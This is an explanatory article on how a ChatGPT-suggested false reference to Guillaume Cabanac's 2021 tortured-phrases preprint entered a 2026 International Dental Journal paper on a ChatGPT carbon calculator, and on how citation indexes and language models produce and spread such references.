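# The false citation to Guillaume Cabanac in the International Dental Journal

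## Who is Guillaume Cabanac, and what is a hallucinated reference?

On 3 January 2026 the *International Dental Journal* published *Prompt-Driven ChatGPT Carbon Calculator for Dental Practices* (Duane, Ashley and Larkin, 2026), a study of whether OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT can estimate the carbon emissions of dental practices. Its reference list included a 2021 article in *Nature* by the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac and two colleagues, but *Nature* never published that article. According to *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), a *Nature* feature, Cabanac found the entry through a Google Scholar alert and reported it on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers, and the dental journal corrected the paper in March.

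### References, DOIs and preprints

A reference is an entry in the list at the end of a scholarly paper. It identifies another publication by its metadata: the authors, title, journal and year, and often the volume, pages and DOI. A citation is the pointer in the text, usually a small number or a name and date, that directs the reader to that entry. The reader can then find the publication and check whether it supports a claim that the paper doesn't prove itself. References also give researchers credit, since services such as Google Scholar count how often other papers cite a work and alert its author to new citations.

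A DOI, or digital object identifier, is supposed to make a publication easy to find. It is a permanent code for one object, with a prefix and a suffix separated by a slash, as in 10.1000/182, the example in the International DOI Foundation's *The Identifier*. A reader enters the code on the foundation's website, which forwards the browser to the publication's current web address. If the publisher moves the article, the same code still leads to it, according to the foundation's *The DOI® System ISO 26324*.

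When a DOI leads nowhere, the cause is often a simple mistake. Crossref, an agency that registers DOIs for scholarly publishers, lists the usual ones in its *DOI error report*: a publisher prints a code before registering it, or prints one that differs from the registered code, or a reader types the digit 1 for the letter l. A dead DOI is therefore a reason to search for the title, but it proves nothing by itself. A DOI that leads to an unrelated work is more misleading, because a reader who sees a real article load may not check further. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), an analysis of 100 hallucinated references in papers that the AI conference NeurIPS accepted in 2025, found misleading identifiers of this sort in 29 of the references.

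A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly before, or without, formal publication in a journal. It has not been through the peer review that journals normally require, in which outside experts can demand changes or advise the editor to reject the paper. Preprints can have DOIs too, so the same research may exist in two or three versions with different metadata, and an author can correctly cite any of them. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) counted the versions of 997 papers and found both a preprint and a journal article for 112 of 250 in quantum computing, but for only one of 250 in medicine. Cabanac posted his 2021 paper as a preprint and never published it formally, so a reference that puts a journal's name beside its title leads readers to believe that editors and reviewers approved it.

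PubPeer, where Cabanac took his complaint, dates from 2012, and discussions there have led to corrections and retractions, according to Retraction Watch's *PubPeer founders reveal themselves, create foundation* (2015). The PubPeer Foundation, a Californian non-profit, runs the site. Anyone can comment on any publication that has a DOI or a similar identifier. Under the rules in PubPeer's *Frequently asked questions*, commenters must rely on publicly verifiable information and may not allege misconduct. The site alerts the authors, who have a permanent right of reply. Moderators check tone and sourcing but do not review the science. A complaint about a faulty reference fits these rules well because anyone can look for the missing article, but the journal decides whether to change the paper.

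### Hallucinated, fabricated and corrupted references

ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that generates text by predicting what comes next. An LLM can write a perfectly formatted reference to a publication that doesn't exist. The table defines the three terms needed to describe what can go wrong. Every person, title and journal in its examples is invented.

| Term | Meaning | Invented example |
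|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated reference | A language model produced it, and it matches no real publication as described | A dentist asks a chatbot for a source on clinic lighting and gets "Holm P. (2020). Lighting and energy in dental surgeries. *Journal of Northern Dentistry*." No such article exists. |
| Fabricated reference | The claimed work does not exist at all | "Ferro A., Holm P. (2021). Heating demand in rural dental clinics. *Journal of Northern Dentistry*, 14, 201–209." Ferro and Holm never wrote it. |
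| Corrupted reference | It is traceable to a real work, but some of its details are false | "Ferro A. (2019). Water use in small dental clinics. *Journal of Northern Dentistry*." Ferro did write this paper, but only posted it as a preprint. |

"Hallucinated" describes where a reference came from, while "fabricated" and "corrupted" describe how closely it matches a real work, so the labels can overlap. The chatbot's entry on clinic lighting is both hallucinated and fabricated. If a dishonest author made up the same entry by hand, it would be fabricated but not hallucinated. An author who copies the wrong journal name from old notes produces a corrupted reference without AI.

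That last possibility is ordinary. Naddaf and Quill point out that authors were misspelling names and getting years, journal titles and DOIs wrong long before chatbots, and Kathryn Weber-Boer of the research-data company Digital Science told them that human and machine errors can often overlap. Readers see only the printed entry, so it is much easier for them to check whether the details are right than to find out how they went wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch observe that bibliographic metadata is one of the few kinds of LLM output that anyone can verify against an authoritative outside record.

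Researchers distinguish fabricated references from corrupted ones, but they use various names for the two. *CiteCheck* (2026), which describes a tool for detecting faulty references, calls a reference a "minor hallucination" when the intended paper exists and its title is mostly intact but other fields are wrong, and a "major hallucination" when the paper is plausible but non-existent. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* counts 66 of the 100 NeurIPS references as total fabrications. The distinction is not always clear. A reference can combine real authors, a partly correct title and a journal that never published the work, and somebody then has to decide how much must be correct for it to count as pointing to the real paper. The wording can also be confusing, since many writers, including Naddaf and Quill, use "citation" for both the entry in the list and the pointer in the text.

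### Cabanac and the Problematic Paper Screener

Guillaume Cabanac, whose name appeared in the dental paper, looks for unreliable scientific publications. He is a professor of computer science at the University of Toulouse and holds a research chair called "Decontamination of the scientific literature" at the Institut Universitaire de France, according to *Guillaume Cabanac*, a profile from STM, the academic publishers' trade association. He came to the subject through an interest in what readers do to texts. *Guillaume Cabanac tracks fake science* (Hautemulle, 2022), a portrait for the French research agency CNRS, recounts that he wrote his doctoral thesis on how groups annotate digital documents, joined the same Toulouse laboratory as an associate professor in 2009, and completed a further dissertation, "Questioning scientific texts", in 2016. He also works on NanoBubbles, a European project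 on how, when and why science fails to correct itself.

His best-known tool is the Problematic Paper Screener (2021), a public website that searches the published literature for papers wholly or partly written by software. He built it with Cyril Labbé, a computer scientist in Grenoble, and the Russian mathematician Alexander Magazinov. *The 'Problematic Paper Screener' automatically selects suspect publications for post-publication (re)assessment* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2022) describes the method, which uses "fingerprints", strings of words that a known text generator tends to produce and that a competent author would hardly ever write. The screener searches for these strings in Dimensions, a full-text search engine for scholarly papers, and lists the matches with their DOIs and any existing PubPeer comments. People then read the papers and confirm or reject the suspicion.

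By October 2021 the site had listed 2,088 suspect papers. Users had classified 744 of them as problematic and had not yet assessed the other 1,344. Of the listed papers, 264 contained text from SCIgen, a program that generates nonsensical computer-science prose, and 1,694 contained signs of automated paraphrasing.

The automated screening produces leads, and its makers have raised the threshold for a lead as the lists have grown. Hautemulle reports that in 2022 they counted papers with at least two suspicious phrases, and at least 98% of those were confirmed as plagiarism on reassessment. More than 1,500 of the nearly six million articles published in 2021 met that threshold, compared with 416 from 2018. By June 2026, the Problematic Paper Screener's *‘Tortured Phrases’ Detector* displayed only articles with at least five phrases or at least one that was unmistakable. These made up 3% of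 all the articles in which it had found any phrases.

The screener has since begun to check reference lists too. It flags papers that cite retracted work, work under an expression of concern (a journal's published warning that a paper is in doubt), or work that the screener's own detectors have caught. These checks all concern cited papers that exist, rather than references to articles nobody wrote.

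*Nature* put Cabanac on its list of ten people who helped shape science in 2021, under the nickname "deception sleuth". The journal calls the list "not an award or a ranking", according to *2021’s 10 most influential people in science*, a summary from CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service. By then his website was tracking more than 400 phrases in over 2,000 papers, and more than 120 manuscripts had been withdrawn.

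### The 2021 preprint on tortured phrases

The work that earned him that place is also the one garbled in the dental paper's reference list. *Tortured phrases*, a 2021 preprint by Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, named an oddity they had noticed in recent computer-science papers. Its main title is *Tortured phrases: A dubious writing style emerging in science*, and its subtitle is *Evidence of critical issues affecting established journals*. *Nature* ran a news story about the preprint that year.

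A tortured phrase is a strange expression used in place of an established technical term. Cabanac and his co-authors give examples such as "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence, "profound neural organization" for deep neural network, "irregular timberland" for random forest (a statistical method) and "flag to clamor" for signal to noise. Each replaces the words of the term with synonyms, which no one who knows the field would do. The motive is probably to avoid plagiarism detectors, which would match paragraphs copied from a genuine article. The cheat runs the copied text through paraphrasing software and doesn't read the result. When Cabanac and his co-authors entered the standard terms into Spinbot, a free rewriting website, it returned the tortured versions. It also changed the proverb about the road to hell to "The way to damnation is cleared with sincere goals."

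They found the first phrases by chance and used those to find more. On 25 May 2021 they searched Dimensions for 30 phrases and ranked journals by the number of matching articles. The search was imperfect, since a phrase like "enormous information" can also occur in an innocent sentence. *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, an established journal from the large publisher Elsevier, stood out at the top of the ranking.

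The authors then collected 1,078 full-length articles that the journal had published between February 2018 and June 2021, along with their submission and acceptance dates. The median time from submission to acceptance fell from 161 days for the 2018 to 2020 volumes to 25 days for the early 2021 volumes, even though the journal had accepted 499 articles for four volumes, up from 174 for four volumes a year earlier. Dozens of articles shared almost identical dates of submission, revision and acceptance. The authors could think of no normal editorial process that would produce this pattern.

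They also took the abstracts of 389 articles that the journal had accepted in under 30 days and ran them through a program designed to detect machine-written text. It gave 81% of them a score above 0.9 out of 1, compared with 3% of some 139,000 abstracts from articles that Elsevier published in 2021. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because honestly translated papers can also score high. When the authors put 50 Chinese abstracts through Google Translate, 36% scored above 0.9. Translation alone hardly accounts for 81%, but the authors presented their findings as hints rather than proof of how the texts were produced. They estimated that the journal had accepted around 500 questionable articles. As of 17 June 2021, nobody had commented on any of the 1,078 articles on PubPeer. By 12 July, Elsevier had issued expressions of concern for six of the journal's special issues.

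The last part of the preprint examines individual papers, and there Cabanac and his colleagues describe the same fault that later brought his name into a dental journal. Their abstract lists the "citation of non-existent literature" among the questionable features, along with tortured writing and the unacknowledged reuse of images. The example is a 2020 article on blockchain and finance, published about two years before ChatGPT was released. Its reference list contained items that they could not identify or that did not exist, with links that were broken or led to unrelated publications. One title included the words "counterfeit neural organization". The article's text credited that item to a "Kiyoshi Erwang", but the list named different authors, and Cabanac and his colleagues could not establish whether Erwang was a real person. The tortured wording in the titles suggests that rewriting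 software had altered the reference list along with the rest of the article, so some entries may be garbled versions of real works.

Cabanac and colleagues posted a PubPeer comment on each of the dubious papers they discussed. They left those papers out of their reference list to avoid distorting the scholarly record.

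## How did the false reference come to light, and how did the journal respond?

According to Naddaf and Quill, Cabanac found the dental paper through a Google Scholar alert, which surprised him because he didn't recognise the reference that carried his name.

The reference list was already several months old. Duane and colleagues recorded consulting nine online sources on 16 May 2025 and three more on 24 October 2025, so they worked on the list at least twice, five months apart. The entry naming Cabanac has no consultation date, so it's unclear from the list when they added it.

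The journal published the paper online on 3 January 2026 and included it in its February issue, according to *Can AI help dental practices cut their carbon footprint*, a trade-press report in Dental Tribune. Cabanac reported the false reference on PubPeer before the end of January. In March, between eight and thirteen weeks after the paper appeared online, the journal corrected it by replacing the false entry with a reference to Cabanac's preprint. *Nature* published Naddaf and Quill's account on 1 April.

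### Why the alert reached Cabanac

Google Scholar uses software to find citations in reference lists. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Aaron Tay (2025) explains that such an index collects scholarly documents, extracts the entries from their reference lists, tries to match each entry to a work it already holds, and adds up the matches to get citation counts. Google Scholar's software looks for a heading such as "References" with separate entries below it, and its *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters* warn publishers that no human operators enter or correct the references.

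Matching is the hard part because even genuine references vary. Authors abbreviate journal titles differently, drop initials and make typing errors. If the software requires an exact match, a researcher can lose a citation over one wrong initial. If it tolerates too many differences, it credits people with citations that belong to somebody else, or to nobody. Tay notes that every index has to balance these errors.

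The invented references in the table above show how a false entry can get through. Software that allows for small errors will probably link the corrupted reference on water use to Ferro's preprint and count a citation. It might link the fabricated reference on heating to a real paper by Ferro with a similar title, or find no match.

The entry in the dental paper resembles the water-use example. It gave the names of Cabanac and his two co-authors, and the year and main title of their preprint, so the software had several details to match. A wrong journal name does not always prevent a link, because the same research often appears in more than one place.

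The alert is a by-product of this matching. A researcher with a Google Scholar profile can follow "New citations to my articles" to get an email when a newly published article cites any work in the profile. Researchers can also ask for alerts about citations to a single paper, or about new papers that match a search. The emails go out right after the service adds new papers, usually several times a week, according to Google Scholar's *Search Help*. Any of these alerts could have brought the dental paper to Cabanac's attention.

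None of them involves checking that the reference is accurate. Google Scholar puts a symbol beside some citation counts in researchers' profiles to show that they may include citations of other works, and describes those counts as automatic estimates. A researcher who receives an alert has to open the new paper and read its reference list to discover that an entry is wrong.

The false reference came to light largely because it named Cabanac, who was receiving citation alerts and had come across non-existent references before. If it had credited invented authors, nobody would have received an alert about their own work. Many real authors would have been less suspicious than Cabanac, since an email announcing a new citation is usually good news.

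### How non-existent works collect citations

When Google Scholar can't match a reference to any document it has found, it may still create a record for the cited work. These records appear in search results with the label "[CITATION]" before the title. Google Scholar describes them as articles that other scholarly articles have referred to but that it hasn't found online. They usually have no link to a text and never have an abstract, because the software only has the details given in other works' references.

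These records are useful because a book that exists only in print, or an article on a website that Google's software can't enter, may be real and often cited. Tay has such records for some of his own blog posts, which scholars have cited although Google Scholar doesn't index the blog. But a record for a nonexistent article looks just like a record for a real one that isn't online, and both can accumulate citations.

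Tay examined one false reference that had reached 43 citations, after a post on the social network Bluesky had drawn attention to it. It credited a nonexistent work to two researchers, Williamson and Piattoeva, who had published on related topics in 2019 and 2020. Some of the papers citing it were dated 2019 and 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Tay takes these dates as a sign that people may have started the error by confusing two similar papers or copying an entry carelessly. The evidence is weak, though, because the citing papers came from very poor sources and their dates may be false.

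However the error began, it could spread in several ways. Authors could find the record in Google Scholar and cite it without looking for the text, or copy the entry from another reference list. Reference managers and library search systems can also pass on Google Scholar's metadata. Tay found that on some publishing platforms, a link beside a false reference opens what looks like a normal library catalogue record, with an option to request a copy from another library.

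Chatbots that search the web can make the same mistake. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the Williamson and Piattoeva work, it replied that the work existed and offered as its source a journal's webpage that only cited the non-existent work. The paid version sometimes found the Bluesky post and recognised the reference as false, but its answers changed with the wording of the question. A person who checks a doubtful reference this way may become more confident in it.

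Unlike Google Scholar, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, two databases that many AI research tools rely on, appear to display only references that they can match to works they hold. This prevents a non-existent work from getting its own record, but a loose match can still add a false citation to a real paper. Google Scholar users can hide the "[CITATION]" records by unticking a box beside the search results.

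Google Scholar probably didn't create a record of this kind for Cabanac's supposed *Nature* article from the dental paper alone. Tay suspects that it requires some minimum, such as several papers citing the same work, before it creates a record. If so, the alert more likely came from a match with the real preprint. This remains an inference because Google doesn't publish its matching rules.

Google Scholar adds new papers within days but says that updates to existing records take six to nine months, or a year or longer. On that schedule, a correction made in March 2026 might not appear there before September. If its software had linked the false entry to Cabanac's preprint, the delay would barely affect the citation count, because the corrected reference leads to the same preprint. If it had created a separate record for the *Nature* article, other authors could have kept finding and citing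 that record for months after the journal fixed the paper.

### Brett Duane's explanation

Brett Duane, of the School of Dentistry at Trinity College Dublin, is the first of the dental paper's three authors. Naddaf and Quill report that he acknowledged that ChatGPT helped the team find possible references and said that they checked all of them. He described the entry naming Cabanac as "a corrupted citation, originating from an LLM suggestion", which they had added inadvertently.

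This answer is fairly candid, because Duane could have blamed a typing error and nobody outside the team could have disproved it. The answer is also the main reason for calling the reference hallucinated as well as corrupted.

Duane's claim that the team checked every reference is harder to accept, because looking for the article on *Nature*'s website or comparing the entry with the preprint should have exposed the problem. But somebody who pasted the title into a search engine would have found a real work by the right three authors, and might reasonably have accepted the reference without comparing the journal name. Duane may also have meant that the team had a checking procedure which this entry somehow escaped. The published explanation doesn't make clear which of these happened.

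In their introduction, Duane and colleagues warn that ChatGPT can invent sources, and they assessed, among other things, whether its answers gave verifiable references. The original text mentions a literature search but not ChatGPT's part in it, and presents ChatGPT only as the tool under study. Readers of that version therefore had no reason on that account to check the references more closely. This is consistent with Duane's statement that the error was inadvertent, but it suggests that knowing about hallucinated references, even well enough to write about them, was not enough to prevent the team from printing one.

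### What the journal did

The journal's only known response is the correction. Web searches found no statement about the case from its editors or from Elsevier, which also publishes *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, the journal Cabanac examined in 2021.

A copy of the dental paper from the US National Library of Medicine's website has the reference list as first printed, with the false entry at number 11. Searches find neither the PubPeer thread nor the correction notice, so the account here of what Cabanac wrote and what the journal changed comes from Naddaf and Quill's feature. The exact wording of the notice is not known.

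The wording matters because some corrections are more informative than others. The *International Dental Journal* has published separate notices for other papers. For example, the *Corrigendum to ‘Decoding Epigenetic Enhancer–Promoter Interactions in Periodontitis via Transformer-GAN’* identifies the original article by title and DOI. In it, the authors regret leaving a research centre at Ajman University out of their acknowledgements and apologise for the inconvenience, so a reader can see what was missing and who took responsibility.

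A similar notice for the carbon-calculator paper could have told readers that a chatbot had suggested the faulty reference, or it could have given only the old and new entries, correcting the list without explaining the error. It is unclear who asked for the correction. Duane's team may have approached the journal after an alert from PubPeer, or the editors may have acted on Cabanac's report. It is also unclear whether anyone at the journal rechecked the paper's other 22 references.

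In a case that became public later in the year, another journal's editor took a more active part by alerting the academic affected. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that the editor in chief of *Disability Studies Quarterly* emailed Sarah S. Richardson on 31 March, the day before *Nature* published its feature, about a hallucinated citation involving her work. Richardson had seen such citations in her students' assignments, but the editor's message surprised her. Cabanac, by contrast, had learned of the false citation to him from Google's software and reported it himself.

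## What was wrong with the reference, and did the dental study depend on it?

Much of the faulty reference, number 11 in the dental paper's list, was correct. The table compares it with the preprint that Cabanac and colleagues actually posted.

| Element | Entry 11 as first published | The real preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Cabanac G., Labbé C., Magazinov A. | Guillaume Cabanac, Cyril Labbé, Alexander Magazinov |
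| Year | 2021 | 2021 (version of 12 July) |
| Title | *Tortured phrases: a dubious writing style emerging in science* | The same, with the subtitle *Evidence of critical issues affecting established journals* |
| Where it appeared | *Nature* | arXiv, a public preprint server; no journal published it |
| DOI | A code that did not lead to the preprint | A code that leads to the preprint on arXiv |

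The false journal name matters more than the missing subtitle, because a reader who trusted it would search *Nature*'s 2021 issues and not find the paper. Authors often drop subtitles, so that omission hardly matters.

Naddaf and Quill report that the DOI did not lead to the preprint, but they don't give the DOI itself. The National Library of Medicine's copy of the dental paper shows no DOI for entry 11, or for any other journal article in the reference list. The DOI may have led nowhere or to some other publication.

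One candidate is Nature's news story about the preprint, *'Tortured phrases' give away fabricated research papers*, which was published in August 2021 with its own DOI. Cabanac's publication list on the Problematic Paper Screener website describes the preprint as an arXiv paper featured in *Nature* and credits the news story to a different author, Else. If Duane's team had meant to cite the news story, they would have had the journal and year right but the title and all three authors wrong. The entry is much closer to the preprint, and the journal corrected it as a citation of the preprint. Nothing published so far shows whether the faulty DOI belonged to the news story.

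### The sentence that cited it

Duane and colleagues cite entry 11 once, in their introduction, where they list ChatGPT's weaknesses in assessing sustainability. They write that it may "overlook relevant but less-cited datasets", leave out whole categories of environmental information, or give biased answers because of restricted access or ranking algorithms, which set the order of search results.

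These are reasonable worries. Suppose a dentist asks ChatGPT about the emissions from washing surgical gowns, and the best figures are in an obscure government spreadsheet or a journal that charges for access. ChatGPT might rely on a popular webpage with worse figures, and the dentist would have no way of knowing. But the cited work should contain evidence that this happens.

The preprint has no such evidence. It dates from July 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it doesn't deal with environmental data. Cabanac and his co-authors discuss two of OpenAI's earlier language models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, as possible sources of fake scientific text, but they don't examine which facts or datasets a model finds in response to a question.

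A few passages come near the subject of coverage and access. The authors say they searched the literature with Dimensions because it covers more of it than two rival databases, Web of Science and Scopus, and is free for research of this kind. They warn that its index ignores punctuation, so a search can return articles that don't contain the phrase. They also want more abstracts to be openly available, which would help software detect synthetic text. These passages concern tools for finding suspicious papers, so they can't support a claim about what ChatGPT overlooks when it estimates a dentist's emissions.

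The reference number might be in the wrong place. The next sentence in the dental paper states, without a reference, that ChatGPT often produces flawed output. The preprint would suit that sentence a little better because it documents a lot of garbled text. However, Cabanac and colleagues reproduced the tortured phrases with Spinbot, whose flaws are poor evidence about ChatGPT.

The previous paragraph, which warns about invented sources, is a better match because the preprint has a section on references to non-existent literature. But that warning already has a suitable source, a 2023 article in *Cureus* by Alkaissi and McFarlane about hallucinations in ChatGPT. It is entry 10 in the reference list, directly above the hallucinated reference.

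Replacing the *Nature* entry with the preprint lets readers find the work, but the preprint doesn't support the sentence in the introduction if that sentence still has its original wording. Naddaf and Quill list such mismatches between a citing paper's claims and its sources among the errors that predate chatbots.

The claim about ChatGPT may still be true. Later in the paper, Duane and colleagues say that ChatGPT can use only sources that don't require a login or payment, which would explain the problem of restricted access. They give no reference for that statement either.

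### Three prompts and one imaginary practice

In the rest of the dental paper, Duane, Ashley and Larkin run a small test of whether ChatGPT can replace a spreadsheet by giving the same answers in conversation. The spreadsheet is an Excel carbon calculator for dental practices, which Duane, Steinbach and Mackenzie (2024) introduced in the *British Dental Journal*. Some users found it simple, while others struggled with it.

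A calculator of this sort multiplies the amount of each activity by an emission factor, which is the greenhouse gas that one unit of the activity causes. The result is in kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent, which counts other gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. The study's factor for a mile in a petrol or diesel car is 0.53 kg, so a ten-mile journey counts as 5.3 kg. The calculator adds up the results for travel, energy, waste, water and purchases.

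Duane and colleagues tried three prompts, which they call variants:

- Variant 1 was a single sentence asking for a carbon footprint for "my dental practice", with recommendations and references. It included no information about the practice.
- Variant 2 was a long, structured prompt. It told ChatGPT to ask 15 questions about the practice, apply a list of emission factors from the prompt, give the yearly total, name the largest source of emissions and recommend improvements.
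- Variant 3 used the same questions and factors, but told ChatGPT to base its recommendations solely on a guide from the Centre for Sustainable Healthcare, a British organisation.

The authors answered ChatGPT's questions with invented data for one practice, taken from the 2024 paper. The practice opens 220 days a year, has the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff and receives 2,654 patient visits. They then compared ChatGPT's answers with the spreadsheet's, and judged for themselves how specific and useful the recommendations were and whether they came with credible sources. They acknowledge that these judgments were subjective.

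They also noticed that ChatGPT seemed to learn from one prompt to the next, although they had asked it not to remember, so they used two accounts, Duane's and Larkin's. But there were three prompts, so at least two must have shared an account, and an earlier conversation could still have influenced a later one.

### The totals

With the structured prompt, ChatGPT almost exactly matched the spreadsheet. The figures below are kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per year.

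| Source of emissions | Invented data | Excel | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff travel | 587.5 car miles a week | 13,701.6 | identical |
| Patient travel | Survey of 30 patients, scaled up to 2,654 visits | 9,040.1 | identical |
| Purchases | £45,454.80 a year | 5,975.8 | identical |
| Energy | 5,387 kWh of electricity and 11,457 kWh of gas a year | 3,886.6 | identical |
| Waste | 0.6 bags of infectious and 0.9 bags of domestic waste a week, plus recycling | 232.2 | 246.1 |
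| Water | 41.5 cubic metres a year | 14.0 | identical |
| Total | | 32,850.4 | 32,860 (given as 32.86 tonnes) |

The whole difference of 13.9 kg comes from waste. It is about 0.04% of the total, or the same as driving a car 26 miles, using the study's own factor.

The paper's text swaps the two waste figures, giving 232.2 kg as ChatGPT's answer and 246.1 kg as Excel's. The table has them the right way round, as the totals show. Excel's categories add up to its printed total, apart from a 0.1 kg rounding difference, only if waste is 232.2 kg. Replacing that figure with 246.1 kg gives 32,864 kg, which matches ChatGPT's total of 32.86 tonnes.

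ChatGPT may not have made a mistake. At the printed emission factors, 0.6 bags of infectious waste come to 4.55 kg a week and 0.9 bags of domestic waste to 1.04 kg. Over 44 weeks, or 220 working days, the total is 246.1 kg, the same as ChatGPT's figure. The spreadsheet has only 4.3 kg a week for infectious waste, which implies slightly less than 0.6 bags. Perhaps it held a more precise number that the researchers rounded up before giving it to ChatGPT. In that case, both tools calculated correctly from slightly different inputs. The paper calls the difference negligible and doesn't explain it.

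The close match is less impressive than it looks, because the prompt included the emission factors and the authors supplied the data, so ChatGPT only had to multiply, scale up and add. The test shows that ChatGPT could follow the spreadsheet's method for one set of numbers, but not that the method gives the right footprint for a real practice. If an emission factor were wrong, both tools would produce the same wrong answer.

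A dentist who copies the published prompt could also confuse daily and weekly figures. The prompt requires the staff's travel distance and the number of bags of waste per day, but the invented data are weekly. Entering 587.5 miles as a daily figure would raise staff travel from 13.7 tonnes a year to about 68.5 tonnes. ChatGPT's totals match the weekly reading, so it must have received or worked out the correct period, but the paper's text doesn't explain how.

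Variant 1 did much worse. ChatGPT asked for no details, and the paper's table lists its total as 675 tonnes, about 20 times the spreadsheet's figure. ChatGPT also attributed 45.6% of emissions to patient travel and 19.6% to staff travel. In the invented practice, about 42% came from staff travel and 28% from patient travel, so a dentist who followed the general answer would have started with patient travel, the smaller of the two sources.

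The case for Variant 3 over Variant 2 depends on their recommendations, which offer little evidence for it. Variant 2 produced 12 recommendations, although the prompt asked for three to five, and gave no references for any of them. Variant 3 produced 17 according to the results section and 16 according to the discussion. It cited Wikipedia as well as the guide, despite the instruction to use only the guide. Its advice on energy covered electricity in detail but left out gas, which accounts for about 62% of the practice's energy emissions. Duane and colleagues found little difference between the two sets of recommendations, and they present their preference for trusted, open sources as an opinion.

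### Whether the findings rest on entry 11

None of these results depends on the false reference. The spreadsheet and the invented data come from entry 1, the 2024 paper. The emission factors are in the prompt, and the guide for Variant 3 is entry 12. If the authors deleted entry 11 and the sentence that cites it, every number in the study and their reasons for preferring a structured prompt would stay the same. So Duane was right to tell Naddaf and Quill that the error did not affect the conclusions.

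The sentence with the false reference is a warning about ChatGPT, so it doesn't strengthen the study's favourable result. The main limitations in the abstract don't depend on the reference either. They are hallucinations, for which the study cites entry 10, and regional generalisations, which follow from its use of British emission factors. Removing entry 11 leaves one specific warning unsupported, that ChatGPT may miss important environmental data. This warning matters to a dentist who asks an open question, as in Variant 1, but much less to one who gives ChatGPT all the factors.

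The study has more serious weaknesses than this reference. It tested one invented practice, and its authors judged the recommendations themselves. They also don't name the version of ChatGPT they used, which makes the test hard to repeat. They leave trials in real practices to future work.

### Other doubtful entries in the list

Entry 18, like entry 11, has a problem. Entries 18 and 19 name the same six authors, Liu, Yuan, Fu, Jiang, Hayashi and Neubig, and Duane and colleagues cite the two entries together for the claim that the wording of a prompt strongly affects the quality of the output. Entry 19 is *Pre-train, prompt, and predict*, a survey of prompting methods in *ACM Computing Surveys*. Entry 18 is titled *Pre-train prompting for few-shot learning*, but its link leads to the preprint of the same survey. The two entries are therefore one work, listed once under a wrong title, and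 entry 18 fits the definition of a corrupted reference, whatever caused the error.

The details of entry 22 look right, but its subject seems out of place. It is OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, one of the language models behind ChatGPT. The dental paper cites it after advising users to adapt the emission factors to their own region, because electricity, transport and waste systems differ between countries. A report on a language model is an odd source for that advice. Perhaps the authors meant it to support the second half of the sentence, which says that users could easily edit new factors into the tool.

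Entry 23 seems to support only part of the estimate it is cited for. Duane and colleagues estimate that a session of about 50 prompts uses 50 watt-hours of electricity and causes around 24 grams of emissions, and they cite an International Energy Agency dataset on the world's carbon dioxide emissions by sector and fuel. The arithmetic is right, and such a dataset might support the global average of 0.475 kg per kilowatt-hour that they use. But it is unlikely to include the electricity used by a ChatGPT prompt, and the rest of the estimate depends on that figure.

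Some other entries are real but weak. For the claim that ChatGPT gives reproducible results across groups of users, the paper cites a YouTube video comparing four chatbots. Entry 16 reads only "Wikipedia", with the site's address and a date but no article title, so nobody can check which page ChatGPT used. Entry 2 follows a sentence about the need for a more accessible carbon calculator, but it links to data from an international survey of adults' skills. Those data might help explain why some people struggle with spreadsheets, but they can't show what dentists need.

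In describing the March correction, Naddaf and Quill mention only the entry that named Cabanac, so these others may still stand as first printed.

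## How could a language model produce this reference?

A language model can write a reference without looking anything up. It predicts the next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word, from everything before it, adds that piece, and repeats until the reference is complete. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a combination of names, title words and venues that tend to occur together in a research field. References follow such a strict format that the combination looks right whether or not the work exists.

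If somebody asks a model, with web search switched off, for a source on flawed machine-written science, "Cabanac" is a likely surname because he has written so much on the subject. After "Cabanac G.", the name "Labbé C." becomes much more likely, since the two often publish together, and then "Magazinov A." The three names and the year 2021 make "Tortured phrases" a likely start to the title, and those two words make the rest of it likely. The name of the preprint server should come next, but most references in the text that the model learned from have a journal in this position, so a journal name may be more likely. The model never has to check whether these three people published this title in that journal.

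The model gives each piece of text a probability that depends on the pieces before it, written P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). The probability of the whole reference is the product of these probabilities. A high product means that the reference resembles those in the training text, but the work it cites may still not exist.

The same process can produce a perfect reference. If a famous paper's details appear thousands of times in the training text, the correct continuation is the most likely one at nearly every step. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, GPT-5 answered 49 requests without using its search tool, all but one of them about highly cited papers, and got 85.1% of the details correct. For a less famous paper, the model fills the gaps with likely text, and a reader can't tell from the printed reference which details came from the training text and which were made up.

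Chatbots also usually choose each next word partly at random from the likely ones, so the same question can produce a different reference the next time. Asking ChatGPT the dental team's question again would therefore not show how it produced entry 11.

### A false reference made of real parts

Naddaf and Quill analyze the parts of a reference that an AI model generated in an experiment published in 2025. The reference credits Schleider, Abel and Weisz with a 2022 article, *Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions*, in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*, volume 18, pages 351 to 378. The article does not exist, but almost every part of the reference has some basis in fact.

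Schleider has published research on single-session interventions for teenagers' mental health and has published with both co-authors. Some words in the title appear in the titles of their real papers. The volume number is plausible for 2022, and the page numbers are plausible for that volume. The DOI, 10.1146/annurev-clinpsy-081219-102012, leads nowhere, but it begins like the DOIs of real articles in the journal.

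Each part of the reference is plausible given the parts before it. A specialist might be easier to fool than an outsider, because a specialist knows that these people work on this subject. In *The fake citation landscape*, Morley makes this point about a similar reference in materials physics, which combined a real researcher with their subject and a journal they had published in. Morley works for Grounded AI, which sells citation-checking software, but anyone can look up the examples.

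### Why the DOI fails so easily

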